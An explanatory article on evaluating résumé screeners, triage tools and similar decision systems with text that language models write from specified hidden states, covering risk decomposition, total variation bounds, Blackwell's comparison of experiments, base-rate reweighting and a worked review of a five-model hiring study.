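# Testing decision systems on text that language models write from specified hidden states: how to do it, and what it can show

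## Hidden states, observations and simulated test cases

Testing a decision system on simulated cases means running it on invented examples whose right answers the tester fixed in advance. The systems discussed here read text and act on it. A résumé screener decides whom to interview, a triage tool decides how soon a patient should see a doctor, and a bank's fraud check decides which payments to stop. Because large language models can write plausible résumés and patient messages, a tester can specify the facts of a case, have a model write what a person in that position might write, and check whether the system acts correctly. The theory behind the method comes from statistics and is much older than language models.

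### The decision problem

Amin (2026), in *Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents for Cost-Aware Sequential Decision-Making*, treats hiring, triage and fraud detection as one problem. In each, the right action depends on a *hidden state*, s, that nobody can see at the time: whether the applicant would do the job well, how ill the patient is, or whether the person holding the card stole it. The system sees only an *observation*, x, such as a résumé, a message about chest pain or a payment record. The observation is evidence about the state but doesn't settle it, because some good engineers write poor résumés and some thieves make ordinary purchases. The system then takes an action, and how much harm the action does also depends on the state. Rejecting an applicant does a good deal of harm if the applicant was qualified and none otherwise.

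The *loss*, L(a, s), measures how bad it is to take action a in state s. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a simple count of right and wrong decisions is a poor substitute for it, using the example of a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions from photographs that patients send in. First, if missing a melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary follow-up, the doctor may be right to follow up as though the condition were melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, but would score lower on a count of correct diagnoses for doing so. Second, the count relies on hindsight, and a doctor who judges the odds perfectly from the photograph can still be wrong about a particular patient.

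A few symbols make the rest easier to follow:

- π(s) is the *base rate*, the share of cases in the population of interest that are in state s.
- p(x|s) is the *state-conditional distribution* for people: how often each possible text turns up among real people who share state s.
- q(x|s) is the corresponding distribution for the *generator*, meaning the language model together with its prompt and sampling settings.
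- δ is the *decision system*, a rule that turns an observation into an action, so that δ(x) is what the system does on reading x.

*Risk* is the average loss over cases. On cases that people produce, it is

Real risk = Σₛ π(s) Σₓ p(x|s) L(δ(x), s)

In words: take each state and each text that people in that state write, look up what the system's response would cost, weight that cost by how often the combination occurs, and add everything up. On generated cases the sum is

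Simulated risk = Σₛ π′(s) Σₓ q(x|s) L(δ(x), s)

where π′(s) is how often the tester chooses to draw each state. The system and the table of losses are the same in both lines. Only the source of the states and the source of the texts differ. The tester sets π′ and can make it equal to π, provided that somebody knows π. The texts are harder to control, since q depends on what the model happens to write.

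### One résumé through the procedure

Suppose a screener for software engineers sees applicants in only two states, qualified and unqualified. Amin estimates that 5–10% of applicants for such jobs meet the hiring bar. This example uses 10% to keep the arithmetic easy, and it also uses Amin's losses. Interviewing a qualified applicant or rejecting an unqualified one costs nothing, interviewing an unqualified applicant costs $2,500, and rejecting a qualified one costs $40,000. The screener uses a crude rule, interviewing anyone whose résumé describes a finished project and rejecting everyone else.

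The tester first draws a state at random. Suppose it is "qualified", which has a one in ten chance of being drawn. The tester then draws the applicant's features from distributions that differ by state. Amin's own test had four grades of applicant. Amin drew years of experience from a bell curve centred on four years for those worth interviewing, and from one centred on six months for the clearly unqualified. Say this applicant gets four years' experience, a degree from a good university and no finished project. The tester puts these features into a prompt and sends it to the model. Amin's prompt asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for a realistic résumé of 300 to 500 words and for varied writing styles. The screener receives only the résumé, finds no project in it, and rejects the applicant. The tester checks this decision against the state and records a loss of $40,000, because the applicant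 was qualified.

A test repeats these steps many times (Amin used 1,000 résumés) and averages the losses. To see what that average may be worth, suppose that 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people really do describe a finished project. These two percentages are invented. The screener then wrongly rejects a fifth of the qualified and wrongly interviews a fifth of the unqualified, and its real risk per applicant is

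0.1 × 0.2 × $40,000 + 0.9 × 0.2 × $2,500 = $800 + $450 = $1,250

Interviewing everybody would cost 0.9 × $2,500 = $2,250 per applicant, and rejecting everybody would cost 0.1 × $40,000 = $4,000. So reading the résumé saves $1,000 per applicant compared with interviewing everybody, the better of the two policies that ignore it. Judged by accuracy, the screener would look worse than a rule that rejects everybody, because it is correct for 80% of applicants and the rule is correct for 90%, even though the rule costs more than three times as much.

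Out of 100 real applicants, 74 describe no finished project, and only 2 of those 74 (2.7%) are qualified. With these losses, an interview is worth its cost only when the chance that the applicant is qualified exceeds $2,500 / $42,500, or about 5.9%. Rejecting the applicant in the walk-through was therefore the right decision, even though the applicant was qualified. Because a right decision can turn out badly, a single scored case is weak evidence about a system, even when the tester knows the answer for certain.

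Now let the generator write the résumés. Suppose the model tends to supply a tidy project for anyone whom the prompt calls qualified, and leaves out the padding with which weak applicants fill real résumés. Then 90% of its qualified applicants and only 10% of its unqualified ones describe a finished project. With the states drawn at the true base rate, the simulated risk is

0.1 × 0.1 × $40,000 + 0.9 × 0.1 × $2,500 = $400 + $225 = $625

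That is exactly half the real figure, for the same screener.

The usual measure of how far two such distributions lie apart is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

TV = maxₐ |p(A|s) − q(A|s)| = ½ Σₓ |p(x|s) − q(x|s)|

Here A is any event, meaning any set of possible texts. The distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no text in common. Among qualified applicants, the event "describes a finished project" has probability 0.8 for people and 0.9 for the generator, so the distance for this feature is 0.1, as it is for unqualified applicants. Over complete résumés, including wording and layout, the distance is at least 0.1. Total variation distance limits how far simulated risk can differ from real risk, but a distance of 0.1 does not guarantee a small error when mistakes are uncommon and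 some cost $40,000 each.

### What the method replaces

The main attraction of simulated cases is that the tester knows the answer. Any evaluation of decisions needs a known truth for every case. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) state this requirement for experiments on people in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. In one of their examples, a traveller must decide whether to book a flight that may run late. Whether it did is known by the end of the day. But a firm usually never learns whether an applicant it turned away was good, so its own records cannot show how many good people its screener rejected. As Amin observes, a firm that wanted unbiased answers would have to interview applicants at random, and a hospital would have to discharge some patients whom its tool had wrongly scored as low priority, which no hospital could ethically do.

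A tester can also produce as many cases of a rare state as needed. In Amin's test, the top grade made up 2% of the draws, or about 20 résumés in 1,000, which is too few to show much about how a screener treats exceptional applicants. A tester could instead draw 500 top-grade résumés and then weight the results back to the true base rate.

Privacy is another reason to use simulated data. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024), a monograph on testing search engines, recommenders and chat assistants, mentions medical records and e-mail as material that most testers should not see. Simulated data lets them run tests without seeing it, but someone with access must still check the simulated data against the real data. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text, addresses the same need in healthcare and law.

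For systems that hold a conversation, Balog and Zhai compare simulation with three established methods. Fixed collections of test questions are cheap and repeatable but cannot respond to what the system does. Studies with recruited users capture real behaviour, but they are expensive and cannot be repeated exactly, because a person who has done a task once will do it differently the second time. Live experiments on customers are the most direct measure, but they expose those customers to a system that may be worse than the old one. A simulated user can start every trial afresh, and Balog and Zhai suggest that simulation may be the only way to run reproducible experiments on interactive systems. They do not require it to give exact figures, since a tester often only wants to know which of two systems is better. The résumé example gives this view some support, because testing on generated text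 halved the screener's measured risk but still correctly ranked the screener ahead of interviewing everybody.

### From programmed patients to prompted models

Statisticians have long tested their methods on data they generated themselves, checking whether a method recovers the value they put in. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, counted 264 research articles in the 2015 volume of one medical statistics journal and found at least one simulation study in 199 of them. *Standardized Patients in Medical Education* reports that in 1963 the medical educator Howard Barrows introduced "programmed patients", people carefully trained to play a real patient, so that students could practise on them and examiners could assess the students. Researchers later sent such actors under cover into working clinics with a fixed script, as in the Tanzanian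 study *Management Practices and Quality of Care*. Written vignettes cost less than actors. Alexander and Becker described them in 1978 as short accounts of a person or situation that contain the factors thought to matter most to the decision, a definition still used in *Methods to improve quality performance at scale in lower- and middle-income countries*. *Vignette Research Methodology* reports that when Peabody and colleagues compared vignettes with actors in an outpatient clinic, the vignettes came closer to the actors' measure of care than the clinic's own charts did.

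Balog and Zhai trace how software took over the role of the actor in research on dialogue systems. In 1997 Eckert and colleagues built a simulated user that chose each reply from the system's last move alone. It had no goal, and its conversations were unrealistic. The agenda-based simulator that Schatzmann and colleagues introduced in 2007 started with a goal, such as finding a central bar that serves beer, and worked down a stack of things to say until it reached that goal. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes such simulators as stable and cheap to run but limited in their language. Neural networks trained on recorded dialogues came next, followed by language models that need only a prompt. *SimulatorArena* (2025) cites work in which these models play the user in tests of tool use, flight booking and conversations with patients. They sound far more like people than the agenda-based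 simulators did, but the tester has less control over what they do.

### The generator's idea of an applicant

Morris and colleagues urge anyone who compares methods on generated data to ask whether the way it was generated favours some of the methods. In their sample, 97 studies generated data from a parametric model, and 69 of those did not base the model's settings on any data.

Amin drew the four grades of applicant in the proportions 65, 25, 8 and 2%, and the winning screener, which combined the judgements of five language models, started from those same proportions. When Amin made it start from equal proportions instead, its total cost over the 1,000 résumés rose from $562,000 to $794,000. Some of its advantage therefore came from knowing the proportions, which an employer with real applicants would have to estimate. GPT-4o wrote all the résumés and was also one of the models that judged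 them. To check the labels, Amin had three senior recruiters sort 100 of the résumés without seeing the assigned grades, and their majority verdict matched the assigned grade for 89. This is good evidence that a résumé written for a strong applicant looks like a strong applicant's, but not that real strong applicants write such résumés, or that the generated résumés vary as much as real ones.

Language models that simulate people can perform very differently from them. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model stood in for study participants who had to judge whether an AI wrote a text. The model was right 76.4% of the time, while the participants were right 51.3% of the time, close to chance. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) describes direct comparisons of simulated and human users in interactive settings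 as scarce, even though many researchers use simulated users in place of human ones.

The $625 in the résumé example is correct for the generator's simulated applicants. Drawing a million more of them would make the figure more precise but no closer to $1,250. A tester needs to know how closely the generator's qualified applicants resemble the qualified people who will actually apply.

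## What must match for a simulated result to hold

How closely the generated text must resemble real text depends on what the tester wants to claim. The generator can be poor for some claims but must be very good for others, so the tester should write the claim down before generating any text.

### Five claims, from the least demanding to the most

The easiest claim to support is that a system can fail in a particular way. One generated message is enough to show that a triage tool can tell a patient with crushing chest pain to book a routine appointment, provided that the message describes an emergency and a real patient could have written it. How often patients write such messages doesn't matter. It is much harder to show that the tool does not fail. If the tool handles 10,000 generated emergencies without a mistake, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in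 10,000 messages of the sort the generator writes. If a fifth of real emergency messages are of a sort the generator never writes, the result doesn't show how well the tool handles them.

A more demanding claim is that the system reacts to a particular change in the text, for example that a screener marks people down for a two-year career break. The tester has to compare pairs of résumés that are identical except for the break. Editing one line of a finished résumé produces such a pair. If the tester instead asks the model for a new résumé with a career break, the model may also give the applicant a less senior job title.

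Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, measured this kind of side effect in simulated users. They gave several language models personas that consisted only of an age and a sex, and had each persona discuss a book or film with an assistant instructed to be either positive or negative about it. In separate branches of the conversation, they then asked the simulated users about race, citizenship and other traits that a chat about a book cannot alter. If real people were randomly assigned to the two conditions, their answers would follow the same distribution in both. For most of the models, the simulated users' answers did not, although two of the smaller, older models showed very little difference in the film test. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model infers from the whole conversation what sort of person would be having it, so a simulated user whose health coach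 talks in technical terms may become a serious athlete. Part of the measured difference is due to chance, since the estimated distance between two finite samples is above zero even when the underlying distributions are the same. But the apparent effect of the assistant's tone also changed as the researchers fixed more of each user's traits, which suggests that shifts in those traits had distorted it.

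To claim that system A beats system B, the tester needs only the sign of the difference between their scores to be right. Both scores can be badly wrong as long as their errors are similar in size and direction.

Whether screener A's error rate is really 12% depends on the base rates as well as on the text. Suppose A rejects 30% of qualified applicants and passes 10% of unqualified ones. If 10% of applicants are qualified, its error rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%. If the tester draws the two states equally often, the error rate measured in the test is 20%. A tester who doesn't know the base rates can still report the 30% and the 10% separately.

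A claim about money is the most demanding of the five. It requires the error rate in each state, the base rates, the losses and the cost of whatever the system would replace. The résumé screener in the earlier example saves $1,000 per applicant compared with interviewing everybody, but on generated résumés it appears to save $2,250 − $625 = $1,625. A firm with 10,000 applicants a year would therefore overestimate its annual savings by $6.25 million.

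In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between exploratory and confirmatory uses of simulated participants in behavioural science. Using simulated participants to decide which studies to run on people is exploratory, and those studies will catch the mistakes. Offering the simulated answers as evidence about people is confirmatory, and they argue that a good resemblance in earlier tests is not enough to justify it. They cite a replication by Cui and colleagues of 156 published experiments, in which the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

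### Four sources of error

Write r(s) for the system's average loss on texts that people in state s write, and r′(s) for its average loss on generated texts for the same state. Adding and subtracting Σₛ π′(s) r(s) splits the gap between the two risks in two:

Simulated risk − real risk = Σₛ [π′(s) − π(s)] r(s) + Σₛ π′(s) [r′(s) − r(s)]

The sum containing π′(s) − π(s) is the error from wrong base rates, and the one containing r′(s) − r(s) is the error from wrong text within a state.

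These errors can cancel each other out. In the résumé example, r is $8,000 for qualified applicants and $500 for unqualified ones, and r′ is half as large in each case. Suppose the tester wants a good supply of qualified applicants and draws them 4 times in 15, or about 27% of the time, instead of 10%. The base-rate error is then +$1,250 and the text error is −$1,250, so the simulated risk equals the real risk of $1,250 even though both the base rates and the text are wrong. If the tester then corrects only the base rates, the simulated risk falls to $625, half the real figure. A match on a single total is therefore weak evidence that a simulation is sound.

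Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, derive a similar split for panels of simulated consumers, between "wrong WHO" and "wrong WHAT". In their example, a company forecasts demand for a household product from a panel with too many young urban shoppers. Reweighting can fix that if the panel contains enough of the other customers. If the model also overstates how keen young urban shoppers are to buy, reweighting won't correct that, and the company needs answers from real customers. They split their panel by customer profile rather than by hidden state, and a tester can usefully do both. For example, some of the text error among qualified applicants may come from generating too many recent graduates, and reweighting would remove that part.

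Wrong state labels are a third source. Suppose the tester asks for an urgent message and the model writes that the pain stopped last year. That text belongs with the non-urgent cases, so π′ and q in the formula should count it there. Scoring it as urgent adds an error equal to the loss under the requested state minus the loss under the state that the text really fits. With two states and labels that are wrong in 5% of cases, independently of the system's own mistakes, a system that is right 95% of the time will score

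0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

If 5% of the texts are mislabelled, a perfect system would score 95%. If all 11 of the résumés that Amin's recruiters graded differently from their labels were mislabelled, a perfect screener would score 89% on that sample of 100. But a label is wrong only when the text contradicts it. An ambiguous résumé may be labelled correctly, since many qualified people write résumés that look weak.

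The last source of error is sampling noise, the only one of the four that more cases will reduce. The standard error of an accuracy score is √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n). For 10,000 cases at 80% accuracy, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points, however large the other three errors are. For the résumé screener, 10,000 generated cases give a simulated risk of $625 with a standard error of about $40. The real figure of $1,250 is more than fifteen standard errors away, so the usual 95% interval would exclude it. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar result from Egami and colleagues, in which machine-predicted labels were right 90% of the time, but 95% intervals from a regression that used them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

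### How far wrong text can move the risk

Fix one state and one system. Every text x then has a definite cost, L(δ(x), s), which lies between a smallest value m and a largest value M. Some texts are more common from the generator than from people, and others are less common. Because each distribution adds up to 1, the total excess equals the total shortfall, and that common amount is the total variation distance, TV. To turn q into p, one has to move exactly this much probability from the overproduced texts to the underproduced ones. In the worst case all of it moves from the cheapest texts to the costliest, or the other way round, and each unit changes the average cost by M − m. So

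|r′(s) − r(s)| ≤ (M − m) × TV

Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, gives the same inequality for payoffs that run from 0 to 1.

For qualified applicants, the range of the loss is $40,000, so a distance of 0.2 allows an error of up to $8,000 per case. For unqualified applicants, the range is $2,500, which allows an error of up to $500. With 10% of applicants qualified, the average error could be as large as 0.1 × $8,000 + 0.9 × $500 = $1,250 per applicant. The screener's real risk is also $1,250, so at a distance of 0.2 the simulated risk could be anywhere from zero to twice the real risk.

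The actual error can be as large as the bound. In the résumé example, the share of applicants with a finished project was off by 0.1 in each state, which allows an error of 0.1 × $4,000 + 0.9 × $250 = $625. The actual error was that large because the screener acted on the feature that the generator got wrong.

The distance between complete texts, however, is hard to estimate and may be close to 1. If a detector correctly sorts an even mixture of human and generated texts 90% of the time, the distance must be at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. At that distance, the bound allows an error of $32,000 per qualified applicant, which is too large to be useful. The actual error may be smaller, because the detector may rely on punctuation or a phrase the model overuses, and the screener's decisions may not depend on either.

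### Matching the actions instead of the texts

Once a system has chosen its action, nothing else about the text affects the loss. Let u(a|s) be the share of human texts in state s on which the system takes action a. Then

r(s) = Σₐ u(a|s) L(a, s)

If, within each state, a given system takes each action as often on generated texts as on human texts, then r′(s) = r(s) whatever the losses are. This condition, *output match*, is weaker than requiring the texts themselves to match. Wang shows that passing two distributions through the same system can shrink the total variation distance between them but never increase it. The bound of the last section therefore still holds, and is usually much tighter, when the distance between actions replaces the distance between texts.

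For the résumé screener, output match depends on the interview rates among qualified and among unqualified applicants. These rates are 80% and 20% for résumés written by people, and 90% and 10% for résumés written by the generator. A tester who had résumés from 200 people known to be qualified could estimate the 80% rate with a standard error of 2.8 points, and so would probably detect a ten-point mismatch. A customer-service agent writes replies instead of choosing between two actions, but the tester can group the replies by their cost to the firm, for instance by whether the agent granted a refund.

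Output match established for one system and generator doesn't carry over to another system. Suppose 30% of qualified people's résumés contain a spelling mistake, but the generator never makes one. A screener that ignores spelling can show a perfect match. The firm then installs an update that rejects any résumé with a spelling mistake. The new version rejects at least 30% of qualified real applicants, at a cost of at least $12,000 per qualified applicant, but the new rule never applies to generated résumés. The earlier comparison could not have revealed this problem because the old version ignored spelling. A tester therefore has to check the match again whenever the model, prompt or threshold changes.

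The risk is even greater if developers tune the system on generated text. Tuning favours any cue that predicts the state in that text, including cues that exist only because of the way the generator writes.

### What the best possible reader could do

Sometimes we want to know how hard a task is, meaning how well any system could do on texts like these. The statistical theory for this is called the comparison of experiments. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951), which builds on work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, treats an experiment as a set of probability distributions, one for each state. In that sense, p (reading what people write) and q (reading what the generator writes) are two experiments on the same states.

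Any decision rule has an expected loss in each state, and Blackwell called the list of these losses a loss vector. One experiment is *more informative* than another if, for every set of actions and losses, every loss vector attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. Blackwell proved an equivalent condition that is easier to use: for any weights on the states, such as their base rates, the lowest attainable average loss is no higher with the first experiment than with the second.

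Another way to compare two experiments is to ask whether adding noise can turn one into the other. An experiment is *sufficient* for another if some random procedure that doesn't depend on the true state converts its results into results with the same distribution as the other's in every state. In 1951 Blackwell proved that a sufficient experiment is always more informative, and that the converse holds when there are two states. Sherman and Stein extended the equivalence to any number of states for experiments with finitely many outcomes. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

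For a triage example, let urgent and non-urgent patients be equally common. Suppose that the only clue in real patients' messages is the phrase "chest pain", which appears in 70% of urgent messages and 30% of the others. The best possible reader follows the clue and is wrong 30% of the time. Suppose too that the generator describes symptoms so fully that a good reader can tell the state correctly 90% of the time, in urgent and non-urgent cases alike. The best error rate falls to 10%. The generated messages are more informative in Blackwell's sense, since reversing that reader's verdict at random in one case out of four gives an accuracy of

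0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7

which reproduces the clue in the human messages.

None of this determines how a fixed system will score. A simple triage tool might mark a message as urgent if it contains "chest pain", and be wrong on 30% of real messages. If the generator uses the phrase in 85% of urgent messages and 15% of the others, the tool's error rate drops to 15%. If the generator tends to use clinical descriptions instead, and includes the phrase in only 40% of urgent messages and 20% of the others, the error rate rises to 40%, even though a good reader would find these messages easier than real ones. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states the theorem in terms of what every Bayesian decision maker can attain, and such a decision maker picks the best rule for the evidence at hand. The theorem doesn't cover the triage tool, which applies the same rule whatever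 the evidence.

Many pairs of experiments also cannot be ranked at all. Blackwell gave an example with three states in which arbitrarily small changes to the probabilities destroy the relation. In 1964 Lucien Le Cam replaced the yes-or-no comparison with a number, the *deficiency*, which Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models*, defines in terms of total variation distance. With the human texts as the starting point, it is

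deficiency(p, q) = min over K of maxₛ TV(Kp(·|s), q(·|s))

Here K is any random procedure for rewriting texts that ignores the state, and Kp is the distribution of human texts after rewriting. The deficiency is the best such procedure's error in imitating the generated texts, measured in the state where it does worst. Le Cam proved that if the deficiency is below ε and losses run from 0 to 1, then for every rule on the generated texts there is a rule on the human texts whose risk is less than ε higher in every state. *On Experiments* (2025) states a version for average risk, in which the best attainable risks differ by at most ε times the largest loss if the deficiency is at most ε in both directions. In the triage example, the deficiency from generated to human messages is zero, because noise can degrade the generated messages into the human ones. In the other direction it is 0.2, which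 is also the difference between the best error rates.

Mariucci notes that the deficiency cannot exceed the largest within-state total variation distance, so texts that match closely also make the task about equally hard. But two tasks can be equally hard even when their texts differ completely. If every human résumé were translated into French so that a reader could recover the original, the deficiency would be zero in both directions, but the total variation distance would be 1 and a screener that reads only English would be useless on the new texts. A small deficiency therefore shows that the simulated task is about as hard as the real one, but someone testing a particular system still needs that system's outputs to match.

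If a tester can find a rewriting procedure that gives generated texts the same distribution as human ones, perhaps by deleting details and adding spelling mistakes at the right rates, every system's risk in each state will be correct when measured on the rewritten texts. The tester needs human texts to find those rates.

### When a ranking survives

Consider two screeners with these accuracies:

| Screener | Generated résumés | Real résumés | Gap |
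|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| B | 85% | 80% | 5 points |

A leads by 10 points in simulation and trails by 10 points in reality. This could easily happen if A relies on finished projects, which the generator gives to far too many qualified applicants, while B relies on employment history, which the generator reproduces fairly well. A significance test would not catch the error, because with 10,000 generated résumés A's lead would be more than twenty standard errors from zero.

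The real lead equals the simulated lead minus the difference between the gaps. A's lead therefore survives only if

simulated lead > A's gap − B's gap

In the example, the left side is 10 points and the right side is 20. The size of the gaps doesn't matter by itself. If both scores were 25 points too high, even a one-point lead would hold. A tester who knows only that neither score is off by more than g points in either direction needs a lead of more than 2g to be sure of the order. If g is 10, that means a lead of more than 20 points, which serious competitors rarely have over each other, so in practice the tester needs some reason to think the gaps are similar.

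Two versions of a screener that differ only in a threshold probably use the same cues, so similar gaps are plausible but not certain. There is less reason to expect similar gaps from screeners built on different models, especially if one shares a model with the generator, as one of the judges in Amin's test did. There is even less reason to expect them in conversations, because the simulated user responds to the system. If simulated users become athletes when they talk to a technical health coach but not when they talk to a chatty one, the two coaches are no longer facing the same people, and the difference that Lin and colleagues found between conditions becomes a difference between the gaps.

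*LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (Kang, 2025) proves that replacing a benchmark's human judges with simulated people amounts to a change of population, such as moving a test from New York to Jakarta, if and only if two conditions hold. Each competing method must see only the overall score, and the score must depend only on what the method submits, not on how the method produced it. These are sensible rules for a benchmark, but they don't guarantee that the method that wins with simulated judges would win with real ones, and Kang does not expect the scores to agree. The paper also derives how many simulated judgements it takes to tell which of two methods is better for the simulated population.

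Small leads are the most likely to reverse. Hullman and colleagues cite simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues that estimated 12 causal effects and got the direction right for 10. Both failures were among the smaller effects. Hullman and colleagues conclude that a ranking from simulated participants is coarser than it looks, and that only comparison with human data can show how much coarser. For A and B, that comparison would take few résumés. On 400 real ones with known states, B's lead of 10 points would have a standard error of about 3, which is enough to overturn the result from the 10,000 generated résumés.

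## Choosing the states, their frequencies and the features that reveal them

Before a model writes any résumés, the tester has to decide which kinds of applicant exist, how common each kind is, and what each kind tends to put on a résumé. These decisions set how hard the test is and which clues are worth following, so they can determine much of the result before any system runs.

### What counts as a state

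A state should be a fact about the case that would still be true if the text were lost, such as "this patient is having a heart attack" or "this applicant could do the job". "This applicant looks borderline" doesn't qualify, because it describes the evidence, and one more piece of evidence could change it.

Two kinds of case need separate states when some action costs more in one than in the other. In Amin's full table of losses, rejecting a solid engineer costs $20,000 and rejecting an exceptional one costs $40,000, whereas the two-state screener example used $40,000 for both. Eight in ten qualified applicants in Amin's population are solid rather than exceptional, so the average loss from rejecting a qualified applicant is $24,000. An interview is then worthwhile only when the chance that the applicant is qualified exceeds $2,500 / $26,500, or 9.4%, instead of 5.9%. A tester can merge the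 two states and use the average loss, as long as the mix inside the merged state stays the same.

A state can also be worth splitting when every case in it carries the same losses. Heart attacks with and without chest pain are equally urgent, but a triage tool might catch nearly all of those with chest pain and miss most of the others.

Every extra state needs its own base rate and feature distributions, and data to estimate them. In *CreateScore*, Roy (2026) built a CV screener that passes uncertain decisions to a larger language model. Roy used only five hiring criteria so that 139 training CVs would be enough to estimate how often each type of candidate met each criterion.

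The people who bear the losses, such as a hiring manager or a senior nurse, should write the definitions. If the prompt writer writes them, "qualified" is likely to mean whatever is easiest to put in a prompt.

### Where base rates come from

A firm's own records, the obvious source for the frequencies, show its decisions about applicants rather than the applicants' states. Amin took the proportions 65, 25, 8 and 2% from 50,000 applications to five technology companies and from published reports on hiring funnels. A hiring funnel shows how many applicants recruiters passed to each stage. If the recruiters overlooked good people, the simulated population will contain too few of them. Thoroughly assessing a random sample of applicants, including those the firm would normally turn away, is better but more expensive. If 10% of applicants are qualified, a sample of 200 estimates that share with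 a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

The base rate also affects what a screener should conclude from a résumé. In one of Amin's examples, an applicant with a particular résumé has a 15% chance of being qualified when 10% of all applicants are qualified. If half of all applicants were qualified, the chance would be about 60%. A system tuned on a balanced test set will therefore interview far too many people when it is used on real applicants.

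For some claims, a rough estimate of the base rate is enough. On generated résumés, the two-state screener loses $4,000 per qualified applicant and $250 per unqualified one, so its risk is $250 + $3,750 × π, where π is the base rate, the share of applicants who are qualified. The risk is about $438 at a base rate of 5% and $625 at 10%. But the screener is cheaper than either interviewing everybody or rejecting everybody at any base rate between 0.7% and 36%. On résumés written by people, the range is narrower, from 1.5% to 20%, but still includes any plausible base rate for this job.

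### Drawing rare states more often

If only 20 of 1,000 applicants are exceptional and a screener rejects 2 of them, its measured rejection rate for exceptional applicants is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 30%. If 500 are exceptional and it rejects 50, the rate is still 10%, but the interval narrows to about 8% to 13%.

To get the overall risk from such a sample, the tester averages the losses within each state and then weights those averages by the true base rates:

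Estimated risk = Σₛ π(s) r̂(s)

Here r̂(s) is the average loss over the n(s) cases drawn in state s. If σ(s) is the standard deviation of the loss within that state, then

Standard error = √( Σₛ π(s)² σ(s)² / n(s) )

For the two-state screener, which gets 10% of generated résumés wrong in each state, σ is $12,000 for qualified applicants and $750 for unqualified ones. The table shows three ways to divide 1,000 résumés.

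| Qualified / unqualified | Expected plain average | Expected weighted average | Standard error of the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 900 | $625 | $625 | $122 |
| 500 / 500 | $2,125 | $625 | $62 |
| 640 / 360 | $2,650 | $625 | $59 |

Drawing the states equally often halves the standard error compared with drawing them at the natural mix. At the natural mix, the tester would need about 3,900 résumés to reach the same standard error. The plain average is badly wrong in the second and third rows, so a tester who oversamples must reweight.

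The best division makes n(s) proportional to π(s) × σ(s), which here means 64% qualified applicants. This division depends on what the tester wants to measure. If the tester is measuring the screener's error rate instead of its cost, a mistake counts the same in either state, and drawing the two states equally often raises the standard error from 0.95 to 1.2 percentage points. The overall accuracy of a triage tool depends on the share of urgent cases in the same way.

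Reweighting works only if the system judges each case by itself. If a screener picks the best 50 applicants in a batch to interview, applicants face much stiffer competition when half the batch is qualified, and reweighting the results can't correct for that. A system that takes the base rate as an input should be given the true rate, not the rate at which the tester drew the cases.

### How features reveal the state

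The *likelihood ratio* of a feature is how many times more common it is in one state than in another. In Amin's tables, 80% of exceptional applicants and 5% of clearly unqualified ones went to an elite university, a ratio of 16. Larger ratios make the test easier. If the tester has real cases with known states, the ratios should come from those. Otherwise, the tester can run the test with weak, moderate and strong features and see whether the conclusion changes.

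Features also tend to occur together within a state. Suppose that a finished project and a confident summary each appear on 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants' résumés, and that 10% of applicants are qualified. If the tester draws the two features independently within each state, an applicant with both has a 64% chance of being qualified. If the two features always appear together, because both come from having had help with the résumé, the second adds no information and the chance is 31%. Independent draws therefore make the state easier to infer from the text than it really is, and the effect grows with each added feature.

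One remedy is to draw a second hidden trait, such as career stage, and let the features depend on both that trait and the state. Roy's screener judges CVs with a structure of this kind, on the assumption that research experience is most common among mid-career applicants with an academic background and least common among junior applicants from industry. A tester could use a similar structure to generate applicants.

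Features can also be missing. Roy tested the screener on 200 synthetic data-science CVs from Kaggle, a site where people share datasets, and every CV contained usable evidence on all five criteria. Roy points out that real CVs often contain nothing about a given criterion. Roy also chose the criteria after looking at the CVs, to avoid any that nearly everyone or hardly anyone would meet. That makes sense in what Roy calls a controlled testbed, but we can infer little about real hiring from the difficulty of the task.

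### Amin's test of a five-model screener

Amin asked whether combining five language models by the rules of probability, and accounting for the cost of each mistake, would lead to cheaper hiring decisions than having one model score each résumé. Amin used four grades of applicant, each named after the action it should lead to.

| | Clear reject | Phone screen | Interview | Strong hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
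| Share of applicants | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Went to an elite university | 5% | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Years of experience | 0–2 | 1–5 | 2–8 | 5–15 |
| Average number of projects | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Does well in a phone screen | 5% or less | 20% | 60% | 95% |
| Loss if rejected | $0 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Loss if interviewed | $2,500 | $2,500 | $0 | $0 |

Degrees, grades, past employers and technical skills followed similar tables. GPT-4o wrote a résumé from each set of features. The prompt also gave the applicant's grade and asked for an overall impression that matched it.

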